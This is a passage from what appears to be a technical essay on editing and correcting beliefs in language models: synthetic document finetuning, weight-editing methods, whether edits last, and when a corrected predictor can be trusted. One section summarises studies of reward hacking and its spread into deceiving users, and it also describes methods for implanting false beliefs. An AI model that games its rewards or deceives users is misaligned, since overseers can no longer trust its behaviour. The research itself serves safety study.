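| False: a new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False: arithmetic depends on location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Control: travel bookings | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Control: helpful conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Control: mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

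The gap narrowed after all three false claims, by 0.15 on average. In the smaller model it narrowed by 0.08. A fresh probe trained after the fine-tuning gave the same result, so a mismatch between the old probe and the changed network does not fully explain the narrowing.

The controls don't show that falsehood caused the losses. Genuine mathematics problems narrowed the gap by 0.13, almost as much as the false claims did. The number of documents also differed, with 40,000 for cakes, 60,000 for the planet and 80,000 for arithmetic, and the losses in the larger model followed the same order. Most importantly, no control used synthetic documents about true facts. The travel and assistant dialogues differ from SDF documents in format as well as in truth.

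The experiment also included statements that should become more likely if the false claim were true, and the negations of those statements. A coherent model's credences in a statement and its negation sum to 1. For the larger model, the average scores summed to 0.87, 0.97 and 0.98 before training and 0.80, 0.88 and 0.88 afterwards, so coherence worsened in all three cases. For the smaller model, two of the three sums moved closer to 1. These numbers are weak evidence because probe scores are not calibrated probabilities and each average covers only 20 statements. An operator can run the same check with any measure of credence.

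### Mistaking invented things for real ones

SDF documents are full of people, companies and studies that don't exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that training on such documents makes a model more willing to believe in other invented things, which they call reality drift. They give the model an unfinished text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of the next word. For an entity $e$,

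$$p(e)=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}.$$

The separation is the average of $p(e)$ over real entities minus its average over fictional or invented ones. A model scores 1 if it assigns $p(e) = 1$ to every real entity and $p(e) = 0$ to all the others.

Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing unusual AI behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare. The separation between real and invented entities fell from 0.87 to 0.31, even though the invented entities never appeared in the documents. The model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the separation fell from 0.78 to 0.23.

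Truth probes also detected the loss, but the pattern was different. In Qwen, invented things became more believable on the word test, whereas on the probe the average score for real things fell from 76% to 60% and the average for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%. Whether a model has become too trusting or too doubtful can depend on the measure, and a single separation score can't distinguish the two, so the operator should record both averages.

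General ability also fell, with the average score on tests of science, general knowledge, following instructions and using software tools dropping by about six points in both models. Their preferences between pairs of items became roughly half as consistent. This loss matters even for a predictor, which doesn't need preferences, because it shows that the training disturbed much more than the facts in the documents.

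### One model for thousands of claims

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger trained a single model to accept whatever claim appears in a marked field of its prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF.

Every training document follows a short field that states the claim the document treats as true. The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to write as if the claim were true. Some fields contain true facts, so that the model does not learn to associate the field with false claims. Other examples are ordinary questions with no field, an empty field or a field containing an irrelevant claim, answered as the original model would answer them. The main version used about 527,000 examples covering 1,025 facts.

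The researchers then put new claims in the field. Given the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the trained Qwen3-8B calculated the company's age from that year and wrote that it remembered the date. An answer counted towards the belief rate only if the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, an average gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in training facts.

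Those test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. In a direct comparison, the beliefs were also less robust than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, the main version kept its claim through two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

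The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new claims, but most of its answers mentioned the prompt, so its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2. It failed by this measure, though someone who wants corrections to be traceable might prefer a model whose answers mention where a claim came from.

Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into the words that activity makes more likely in the output. When the original model read a false claim in the field, an average of 0.53 of the top ten words concerned falsity or confusion. After training, the average was 0.01, the same as for true claims. However, training also reduced the average for other false statements in the prompt, outside the field, from 1.74 to about 0.3. Some of the apparent belief may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to detect falsehoods in general.

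They then applied Nutter and colleagues' separation test to 24 pairs of real and invented entities and 24 pairs of real and famous fictional ones.

| Model | Average $p(e)$, real | Average $p(e)$, invented | Separation from invented | Separation from famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| SDF on one fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.925 |
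| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.985 |

Ordinary SDF left the models' confidence in real things intact but greatly raised their confidence in invented ones. For a single entity, a rise from 0.008 to 0.343 would normally need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 65, and these models had received none. All the models scored about the same as the original on three standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so an operator who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

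The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. The prompts in the separation test contained no claim in the marked field, so the model held no implanted belief, whereas the ordinary SDF models always did. The new method's training also included ordinary questions answered as the original model would answer them, which may have protected the model.

As a way to correct a predictor, the method has the drawbacks of both putting a claim in context and editing beliefs directly. The correction disappears when the claim is removed from the prompt, and the model has learned to accept claims in that field without weighing evidence, even the claim that light travels more slowly than sound. This is like writing an unverified statement in the format reserved for facts in the Scientist AI data. Sutradhar and Roger describe the method as a research tool and do not recommend it for deployed models.

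### Many edits to one model

An operator who finds one error will probably find more, and the side effects of separate edits can add up. ROME degrades within dozens of edits and AlphaEdit after several thousand. The damage also extends beyond the edited facts. In the title of a 2024 paper cited by Sutradhar and Roger, Jia-Chen Gu and colleagues state that model editing harms the general abilities of language models.

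Simple arithmetic helps explain why a model can seem undamaged after many weight edits. Suppose each edit shifts the output for an unrelated key by 1% of the output's length. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and $n$ edits move the output by about $\sqrt{n}$%, or 10% after 100 edits and 100% after 10,000. If they all point the same way, 100 edits move it by 100%. Real edits fall somewhere in between, and each one is applied to a network that earlier edits have already changed.

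Testing each edit separately would miss this, because every step is small. The operator should keep the original weights and compare the current model with them after every batch. The tests should measure general ability, how well the model separates truths from falsehoods, and how closely its credences in a statement and its negation sum to one. When the scores start to fall, it may be better to return to the original weights and make all the corrections together, for example with MEMIT.

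SDF can also implant dozens of claims in one model. For their adversarial probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 40 facts in a model with 8 billion weights, using 40,000 documents per fact, but they did not report how this affected the model's general ability.

### Damage from falsehood and damage from the method

An operator making a true correction needs to know how much of this harm comes from teaching falsehoods and how much comes from the training procedure. True corrections should be fairly safe if the falsehoods cause most of it, but they carry much the same risk if the training procedure does.

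The best evidence comes from a second experiment by Nutter and colleagues, which trained on the same false claims in two ways. Researchers normally apply SDF to a finished assistant, after the further training, called post-training, that teaches a base model how to respond to users. Nutter and colleagues instead trained a LoRA correction on the base model and added it to the assistant's weights afterwards,

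$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_{\text{assistant}}+\Delta_{\text{SDF}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights and $\Delta_{\text{SDF}}$ is the change learned on the base model. They call this grafting. The table gives averages over five false claims in Qwen3-14B. To make the comparison fair, it uses ordinary SDF at an earlier point in training, when belief in the claims was about as strong as in the grafted model.

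| Model | Belief in the claims | General ability | Separation from invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| SDF on the assistant | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

Both edited models had learned the same falsehoods about equally well, but grafting avoided 94% of the loss in ability and 75% of the loss in separation. Most of the damage must therefore have come from training the finished assistant on documents, not from the falsehoods. The remaining damage could be due to the falsehoods, the documents' style, or the mismatch between the model that learned the correction and the one that received it.

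Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Nutter and colleagues mixed the documents on animal welfare with ordinary text, trained the base model on the mixture, and only then taught it to act as an assistant. The resulting model believed in the entities described in the documents, but its credence in other invented things was only 5 percentage points above a control model's. It scored 92% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 82% for the control and 3% for a model given SDF last. The post-training used only 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial assistant receives.

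*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) also attributes problems such as outputs that run on into random text to training on documents after post-training. In a comment on the post, another researcher reported that a 120-billion-parameter model acted on what it learned from synthetic documents and kept its full abilities when it was trained on them before the assistant training.

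The results also depend on the training recipe. When Nutter and colleagues put a short tag before each document, as Slocum and colleagues do, Qwen's average credence in invented things after ordinary SDF fell from 59% to 28%, and the trained behaviour weakened. The tag probably lets the model confine what it learns about the documents' world to tagged text, which may partly explain why prompt-conditioned SDF also does less damage.

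None of these experiments directly measures the effect of falsehood, which would require two sets of synthetic documents, one about true claims and one about false ones, matched for length, style, novelty to the model and number of invented names. Slocum and colleagues produced true and false sets with the same procedure, but used them only to train probes. True corrections may do less harm because a true claim should conflict less with the rest of what the model knows, but this remains a reasonable guess until someone compares the general damage from matched sets. Even when the correction is true, as with infection and ulcers, a language model writing the documents will invent doctors, hospitals and trials, and the corrected model may learn to believe in other invented ones. Using real trial reports would avoid this source of drift.

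A Scientist AI Predictor would have no assistant training to damage, but fine-tuning could still disturb the calibration it gained from training on its own objective. This could happen if the operator fine-tuned the finished network on documents with ordinary next-word loss, just as late SDF disturbs an assistant. Adding the evidence to the dataset and continuing to train on the original objective would avoid the change of objective, but the operator would still need to check that unrelated credences stayed sound.

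## Testing whether the correction lasts

Developers keep training their models and users keep supplying documents, so a correction that passes every test today may be gone in a month. But a model should give up a correction when it is given good enough evidence against it, so the operator needs a standard for how fast a correction should fade.

### How fast an ideal reasoner would lose it

Suppose an engineer sets the credence that infection is a main cause of ulcers to 0.99, or 4.6 in log-odds. The model then reads documents that blame stress, each favouring the old theory by 2 to 1. If the documents are independent given the true cause, each one subtracts 0.69, and after $n$ of them the log-odds are

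$$4.6-n\log 2.$$

Seven documents bring the credence down to 0.44.

How quickly the credence in the correction falls depends on how much the model trusts the documents. A model that had conditioned on the correction, as in the almanac example, would trust the old textbooks less because they were wrong about ulcers. If each document then favored the old answer by only 1.1 to 1, the first seven would lower the credence to 0.98, and it would take 49 to bring it below one half. One seventh as many documents would undo an edit that overwrites the answer but leaves the model's trust in the textbooks unchanged.

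This fading is useful when the edit was a mistake. Suppose two documents in three favour the true theory by 2 to 1, and the rest favour the false one equally strongly. A belief mistakenly edited to 0.99 would fall below one half after 21 documents on average, while a correctly edited belief would have less than a 1% chance of ever falling that far. But suppose instead that two documents in three blame stress whatever the truth, because their authors copied one another. If the model takes the documents at face value, even a correctly edited belief would fall below one half after 21 documents on average.

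A credence of 0.99 that came from trials would fall at the same rate. The two corrections differ when someone retrains the model from its original data. If that data contains no record of the edit, the credence returns to 0.10. Trials added to the dataset would raise it again in every later run. For a Scientist AI Predictor, even continued training would work against a direct edit, because the edited 0.99 would be an error under its training objective. To keep the correction, the operator has to put the reason for it into the dataset or repeat the edit after every training run.

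### Forgetting without evidence

An ideal reasoner's beliefs about ulcers would not change after reading text about films, because that text is equally likely under any theory of ulcers (a likelihood ratio of 1). But training a network on the same text can undo a correction about ulcers, because training on one subject changes weights that the network also uses for others.

In one example from *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple", which raised that answer's probability to 0.992. They then trained the model on ordinary web text, after removing every passage that contained the prompt's main words or the true answer. The probability of "Apple" fell to 0.297 after 0.4 of a pass through the text and to 0.049 after 1.2 passes. Although the text contained no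 evidence against Apple, an ideal reasoner would need evidence of about 2,400 to 1 against it to lower the probability that much.

Wen and Zhang compared 50 edited facts with 100 that the model had learned in its original training. Editing lowered the share of original facts the model got right from 100% to about 80%, and the share stayed there during further training. Edited facts mostly fared worse. The edited answers had started with probabilities above 0.99 and the original ones with about 0.6, so a very high probability after an edit is a poor guide to how long the edit will last.

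Durability also depended on the editing method and the later training. ROME's edits survived best when the later training used short factual statements like those in CounterFact, and survived poorly when it used web text, film reviews or question answering. Edits by MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes, lasted about as well as original facts in three of the four kinds of training. Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last longer because training presented them in many wordings and stored them across many layers, whereas an edit usually puts one wording into a few layers. That is plausible, but they did not test it by teaching a correction through many varied documents.

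### Counting the edits that survive

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran a much larger test, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The later training taught the models to answer commonsense or multi-step questions unrelated to the edits. Besides overall success, they measured the *edit flip ratio*,

$$\text{EFR}=\frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning but not after}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}.$$

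The drop in overall success can differ from the flip ratio because fine-tuning sometimes makes a failed edit start working. Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. Fine-tuning breaks 15 of them and repairs 5 others, so 80 now work. Overall success has fallen by 10 points, but the flip ratio is 15/90, or 17%.

The table shows success on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, before and after fine-tuning with LoRA.

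| Model and number of edits | MEMIT before | MEMIT after | AlphaEdit before | AlphaEdit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 93.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, 1,000 | 51.4% | 46.5% | 93.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, 10,000 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 84.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.8% | 50.0% |

With 1,000 edits in Llama 2, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 93% to 50%. MEMIT's fell much less, but it started at only half, and the two methods finished close together. The first and last rows are a fairer comparison because both methods started well, and AlphaEdit lost more there too.

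Cheng and colleagues suspect that AlphaEdit's use of spare directions causes this weakness, because fine-tuning could overwrite edits there without raising the fine-tuning loss. This explanation is incomplete, because a plain gradient step changes a matrix only along directions that its training inputs use, so it would leave an edit in unused directions unchanged. But LoRA and common optimisers don't keep strictly to those directions, and changes in other layers can also stop an edit from working.

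Results from one model did not reliably predict results from another. On average, full fine-tuning reduced the edits' success more than LoRA did (38% against 29%). But when full fine-tuning followed 1,000 MEMIT edits, the success rate afterward was 98.7% in GPT-J and 10.2% in Llama 2.

The highest published flip ratio on zsRE is 25%, for AlphaEdit with 10,000 edits in GPT-J. But success in that setting fell from 90% to 50%, so if each edit simply worked or failed, at least 44% of the working edits must have flipped. The success score probably gives partial credit, since one set of exactly 100 edits scored 99.07% and pass-or-fail scoring would have given a whole-number percentage. An operator should set a pass mark in advance and use it for both the flip ratio and the success score.

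### Protecting the edited layers

An operator who has to fine-tune an edited model could freeze the layers that contain the edit. Wen and Zhang found that this worked for single edits. When they edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and later trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. When they trained only five neighbouring layers, the damage was greatest if those five were centred on the edited layer. But freezing slows later learning and becomes impractical once edits occupy most layers.

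Cheng and colleagues got a less encouraging result with 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2. The edit success rate was 96% before further training. It fell to 66% when they trained only the edited layers and to 72% when they trained only the unedited layers, but they report 98% after training every layer. They infer that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each one, which breaks more edits.

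The 98% figure is doubtful. The paper's main results for the same model, method and dataset give 61% to 66% after LoRA or its variant DoRA, and list 98% for GPT-2 XL. The corresponding figure for 1,000 edits, 90.55%, also appears there under GPT-2 XL. If the lower figures are right, training every layer removes about as many edits as training only some. Either way, freezing the edited layers did not protect these edits, perhaps because the other layers no longer used the edited layers' output in the same way.

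### What replaces a lost correction

A model that loses a correction doesn't necessarily return to its old answer. In the example from Wen and Zhang, "Intel" took first place, and the old answer, "Microsoft", never came back as a leading answer. Cheng and colleagues describe an edit that changed a man's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia. Fine-tuning then changed it to London. The edits that survived tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano".

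This differs from the pattern *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites for broader habits, where further training made models revert to tendencies from their original training. It also limits what the masking experiment by Holmov and colleagues implies about durability, because even if the old answer remains in the network after an edit, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily bring it back. An operator who checks only for the old answer would count "London" as a success.

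Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found another way that a correction can partly survive. They taught eight open models invented facts and then trained them on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge a proposed answer declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A true/false test alone would therefore overstate how much of a correction users will see in the answers a model produces.

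Davidson and colleagues also retrained the models on new answers to the same questions, without stating that the old answers were wrong. The models switched to the new answers, but when asked to judge whether each answer was correct, they often accepted both the old and the new. For Mill Bridge, a model would give 1950 as the date but still accept 1920. Its credences in the two dates would add up to more than 1, and further training could later favour either date.

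### Later corrections

Each new correction trains the model further, which can make it forget earlier ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. When each fact was a single sentence repeated in two formats, the model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after training on the twentieth. When each fact had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences, it answered 46% correctly.

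A second experiment separated the effect of how a fact is taught from the effect of how later facts are taught. The researchers taught one fact, then ten more, and tested the first.

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the first fact was taught made no clear difference. A correction's survival depends on how the next person trains the model, so an operator can't protect it just by teaching it well. The later training method may matter simply because repeating one sentence moved the weights further than varied examples did, which the experiment didn't control for. Teaching twenty facts with varied examples also did harm, lowering the average score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting from 81% to 62%.

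For facts on which the model failed every question, the original sentence still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training, and about 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. Such traces can outlast much heavier training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that training on a single document slightly raised that document's probability in OLMo 2, and that nine-tenths of the average increase survived the full training of an assistant. A higher probability for the corrected sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model will use the correction.

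Losses can be smaller when a model learns new facts through stories and questions that require reasoning, as in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026). After each of five batches, the researchers retested the model on all the earlier ones, and its performance on those fell only modestly.

### Whether the model can still weigh evidence

The opening calculation assumed that an edit doesn't change the model's likelihood ratios, so a document worth 2 to 1 before the edit is still worth 2 to 1 after it. But Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found that making many edits can change how a model treats documents on unedited subjects.

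Anand gave Qwen2.5 7B passages that contradicted facts it had learned, and measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the learned one. In the unedited model, these log-odds varied widely from fact to fact. After 1,000 edits to other facts, their spread had shrunk by 36% with a cautious form of LoRA and by 38% with MEMIT, so the model's log-odds depended less on the particular case. Random weight changes of similar size had almost no effect on the spread.

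Editing lowered accuracy when Anand supplied a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one together, from 59% in the unedited model to 47% after LoRA and 45% after MEMIT. On the typical fact, LoRA had made the model less likely to change its answer and MEMIT had made it more likely, so a single measure of how readily the model changes its answer would have put the two methods at opposite ends.

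The LoRA model's score on a general knowledge test did not change after the edits, which is why Anand describes the damage as invisible to standard tests. But the model's perplexity, another standard measure, rose from 9.8 to 29.0, meaning it had become worse at predicting ordinary text. For a predictor, that alone would be a reason to reject the edits.

This problem also affects evidential corrections. Retraining does not remove a trial report from a retrieval store, but it may stop the model from using the report. An operator who edits some facts and relies on retrieval for others has to retest both after retraining.

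### What later learning builds on

A model can also keep stating a corrected belief without that belief affecting what it learns next. Jose and Stastny tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) using *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users. Stating in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable can prevent this other misbehavior, presumably because the model no longer connects hacking with bad conduct.

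Jose and Stastny tried to break the same connection in advance with SDF. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The implanted belief passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including related tasks and attempts to argue the model out of it. The model also judged its own hacking more favourably.

Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. If the new belief had replaced the old association, learning to hack should have done little harm elsewhere, but the four SDF runs ended with higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than the five runs without SDF (0.25 to 0.36). Runs with the permissive prompt and no SDF stayed close to models that never learned to hack. SDF had already raised the score on one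 test before the reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when they left that test out.

A second experiment showed that SDF can steer later learning. About 19,000 documents linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Combining these documents with reinforcement learning made the model clearly more consequentialist. Reinforcement learning alone did not have this effect on the original model, and the documents alone had little effect.

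Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, because the failed attempt used three times as many documents. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The failed one tried to stop a generalisation, while the successful one tried to start one, and the failed attempt may have strengthened the link it was meant to break. The experiments used one model and one set of tasks, and the belief concerned how to judge a behaviour rather than a plain fact.

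An operator can build a similar test for a factual correction. Suppose the corrected model trains on reports that ulcers are common among the nurses on one hospital ward, and then has to predict who else is at risk. If it attributes the ulcers to infection, it should predict a higher risk for the nurses' households. If it still relies on the old theory that stress causes ulcers, it should predict a higher risk for people in other stressful jobs. Direct questions about ulcers might not reveal the difference.

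Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, also found that a model's behaviour can change while its stated beliefs stay about the same. Midtraining is a stage between a model's original training and its training as an assistant. They used 190 million tokens of documents at this stage to teach GLM-4.5-Air a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading runs. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice cut this to 13%, yet the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

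A swing that large isn't necessarily irrational, because only those 164 fine-tuning examples showed which rule to follow. But an operator who only asked the model about the charter would have missed the change.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. After further training in reasoning, the versions still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. The first two scored about the same in more realistic conversations, and all three scored about the same on tasks that required actions.

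Other results are more favourable. In a test by Anthropic, the benefit of midtraining persisted as later fine-tuning grew from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, though that fine-tuning also taught aligned behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model to associate unsafe behaviour with a made-up word, which limited what it later learned from unsafe examples. The method worked in a model with 120 billion weights but not reliably in versions with 30 and 550 billion. These experiments all concern behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about how long a corrected belief about a date or cause will last.

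### A test schedule

A good test must distinguish forgetting from justified revision. The operator can work out in advance how the corrected model should respond to several kinds of further training, then give each kind to a separate copy of the model.

| Further training on | Right change in the credence that infection is a main cause |
|---|---|
| Text about other subjects | None |
| Reprints of the old textbooks | Almost none |
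| A sound new trial in which antibiotics failed | A fall that matches the trial's likelihood ratio |
| Proof that the earlier trials were fraudulent | A return towards 0.10 |

The second row is likely to be hard for a language model, because document credibility made so little difference in the SDF experiments by Slocum and colleagues. The fourth row is hard for any direct edit that left no record of the trials.

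The uncorrected model should be given the same further training, to serve as a control. If its credence that infection causes ulcers also changes after training on other subjects, the training has changed the model's answers about ulcers in general, not just the correction.

1. Before further training, start from the results of the propagation test. The answers that were right after the correction are the ones that later training can flip.
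2. During further training, test often at the start. "Apple" lost most of its probability in less than half a pass.
3. After the training, repeat the full set, and do so again after every later correction.

At each stage, with no reminder of the correction in its context, the model should produce the answer and judge the old and new answers separately. As in the propagation test, the operator should record log-odds as well as passes, and note what replaced any lost answer. If the finished system uses retrieval, the operator should run the whole set again with the retrieval store connected.

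The fact and its consequences need separate flip ratios, because a model may still give infection as the cause after it no longer predicts that antibiotics will work. A test with few questions also can't rule out a low flip rate. If none of 50 working corrections flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

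## Deciding whether to trust the corrected predictor

A corrected predictor may pass every test of propagation, coherence and durability, but its users will ask questions that no test covered. To rely on the answers to those questions, the operator needs a reason to think the predictor's probabilities are still sound. According to one simple argument, a direct edit removes the reason the operator had before.

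### The argument from the posterior

1. The predictor's confidence deserved trust because training had brought its credences close to the Bayesian posterior on a known dataset.
2. After a direct edit, its credences are not the posterior on any known dataset.
3. Its confidence therefore needs a new justification.

Premise 1 only loosely fits a finished Scientist AI Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor may still be overconfident on unusual questions after finite training, and an error an operator has just found may involve one of those questions.

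Language models never had this justification, because nobody trained them towards a posterior over facts. Some come surprisingly close anyway. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past successes and failures. In separate conversations, each model gave the probability of a claim $X$, the probability of each hidden state $z$ (for instance, that the source is careful), and the probability of $X$ in each state. For coherent answers, this residual is zero:

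$$r=\operatorname{logit}P(X)-\operatorname{logit}\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z),$$

where logit means log-odds. The average size of the residual was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. For the other five models it was between 0.15 and 0.37.

An edit can leave closely related beliefs much less consistent with each other. After overwriting, the almanac model gives Mill Bridge a 0.866 probability of having rivets, but its credences about the date imply 0.2. The residual is 3.25 in log-odds, about 40 times GPT-6.1 Sol's average residual. This question was chosen to expose the damage, so its residual is weak evidence about the average over all questions.

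Easier checks could miss the problem. In Potash's experiment, almost all of the probabilities that should have summed to 1 did so, even in models with large residuals. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five models gave "A and B" a higher probability than "A" in only 0% to 10% of cases, but their probabilities moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of dose-response comparisons. An operator should therefore choose checks that involve the edited belief.

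Like a direct edit, an evidential update may not produce the correct posterior. The order of independent pieces of evidence should not matter, yet earlier work cited by Filbry and colleagues found that language models weight evidence by its position in the context. A model corrected with trial reports may therefore end up with the wrong credence, but someone can calculate the right one from the reports and measure the model's error. An unexplained edit from 0.10 to 0.99 can't be checked this way because it comes with no evidence from which to calculate the right credence.

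Premise 2 also has an exception. If the operator has real evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891, and the edit changes every related credence as Jeffrey's rule requires, the result is the posterior on the old dataset plus that evidence. No editing method described so far reliably achieves this. Ordinary edits fall short because they lack a record of the evidence and do not update related credences to match.

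A defender of editing can reply that the edited belief may be closer to the truth. One way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Raising a credence from 0.10 to 0.99 raises the score by 2.29 if the statement is true and lowers it by 4.50 if it is false, so such edits improve the average score if the operator is right in more than 66% of cases. An operator who is right less often should choose a lower credence. This is a good defence of the new credence, but it doesn't cover the thousands of others that the edit may have changed.

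The training that justified trusting the original predictor therefore doesn't justify trusting an edited one. The operator needs new evidence from tests, but the argument gives no reason to reject every edit.

### When a direct edit may be the better choice

Some errors need correcting before a training run can be completed. Suppose a predictor overstates the safe dose of a children's medicine by a factor of ten. The operator can quickly add the right dose to a retrieval store. Withholding answers about the medicine is also quick, and the deployment layer in the Scientist AI design can do this, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that withholding can harm someone who needs the answer. An edit makes most sense when the operator can't attach a store, or when the search would fail to retrieve the dose for many of the questions that depend on it. The edit should then be temporary, with a set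 date for replacing it.

For an isolated fact, such as a catalogue number, an edit may also save effort. Hase and colleagues point out that keeping beliefs coherent takes computation, and that a rational agent stops at some point and turns to other work. They add that comparisons of editing methods seldom hold the amount of computation equal.

Having evidence that can't be shared, such as patient records, gives the operator less reason to edit the belief directly if a review board could read the records and sign a statement for the operator to supply as testimony. Suppose the board would sign with probability 0.95 if infection is a main cause of ulcers and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 19, and the predictor's credence that infection is a main cause rises from 0.10 to 0.68. The records themselves may justify a higher credence, but the predictor can revise its credence if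 the board withdraws the statement.

The hardest case is a predictor that gives good evidence too little weight. Like the models tested by Imran and colleagues, its credence might rise only to 0.27 after a trial that should raise it to 0.57. An engineer can set the credence to 0.57, but the edit doesn't change how the predictor weighs evidence, so a second trial of the same strength will raise the credence only to about 0.81, when it should reach 0.94.

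The operator might also be wrong. To check, the operator can query the predictor for its prior and likelihoods and have a program apply Bayes' rule to them. If the program gets 0.57, the predictor combined its numbers incorrectly. If the program also gets a low figure, the disagreement is about the prior or the strength of the trial's evidence, and the operator should settle that before overriding the predictor.

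### Choosing a route by the cause of the error

The cause of an error largely determines which correction will last, and one error can have several causes. This table lists the checks from least to most demanding.

| Cause | What the operator observes | Correction to try |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to report what the model represents | Another prompt, a fresh context or a truth probe gives the right answer | Change the prompt, or train the model to report better |
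| Failed inference | The evidence is there, but the model combines it badly | Reasoning, a calculation tool, or more training on the original objective |
| Misleading source | The wrong answer follows from a record the model trusts | Add evidence about the fact and about the source |
| Missing evidence | The answer becomes right once the model sees new evidence | Retrieval now, and the training data later |

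Models may often fail to report facts they have stored. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained reusable prompts to bring out answers that a model had not given. On unedited models, these prompts improved average factual recall by 53.9% relative to ordinary questioning, which would, for example, raise a score of 40% to about 62%. Some of that gain could come from better guessing, since a trained prompt can steer a model towards likely kinds of answer. Still, an operator should try several prompts before concluding that a model lacks a fact.

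A prompt can also change a belief instead of revealing it. Smith and colleagues suggest placing the model in closely related situations and observing how its behaviour changes. They warn that test models fine-tuned to misreport their beliefs don't solve the problem, because researchers still have to establish what those models believe. The cause of a model's errors can also change during one conversation. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, the early gap between internal and stated beliefs suggests poor reporting, but the internal beliefs later get worse, which suggests failed inference.

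An operator who suspects a failure of inference can reword the question several times. In Potash's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average residual of 0.26. GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero when the wording changed, so averaging several answers should help. Many of Gemini's stayed on one side of zero, so asking again would not remove them.

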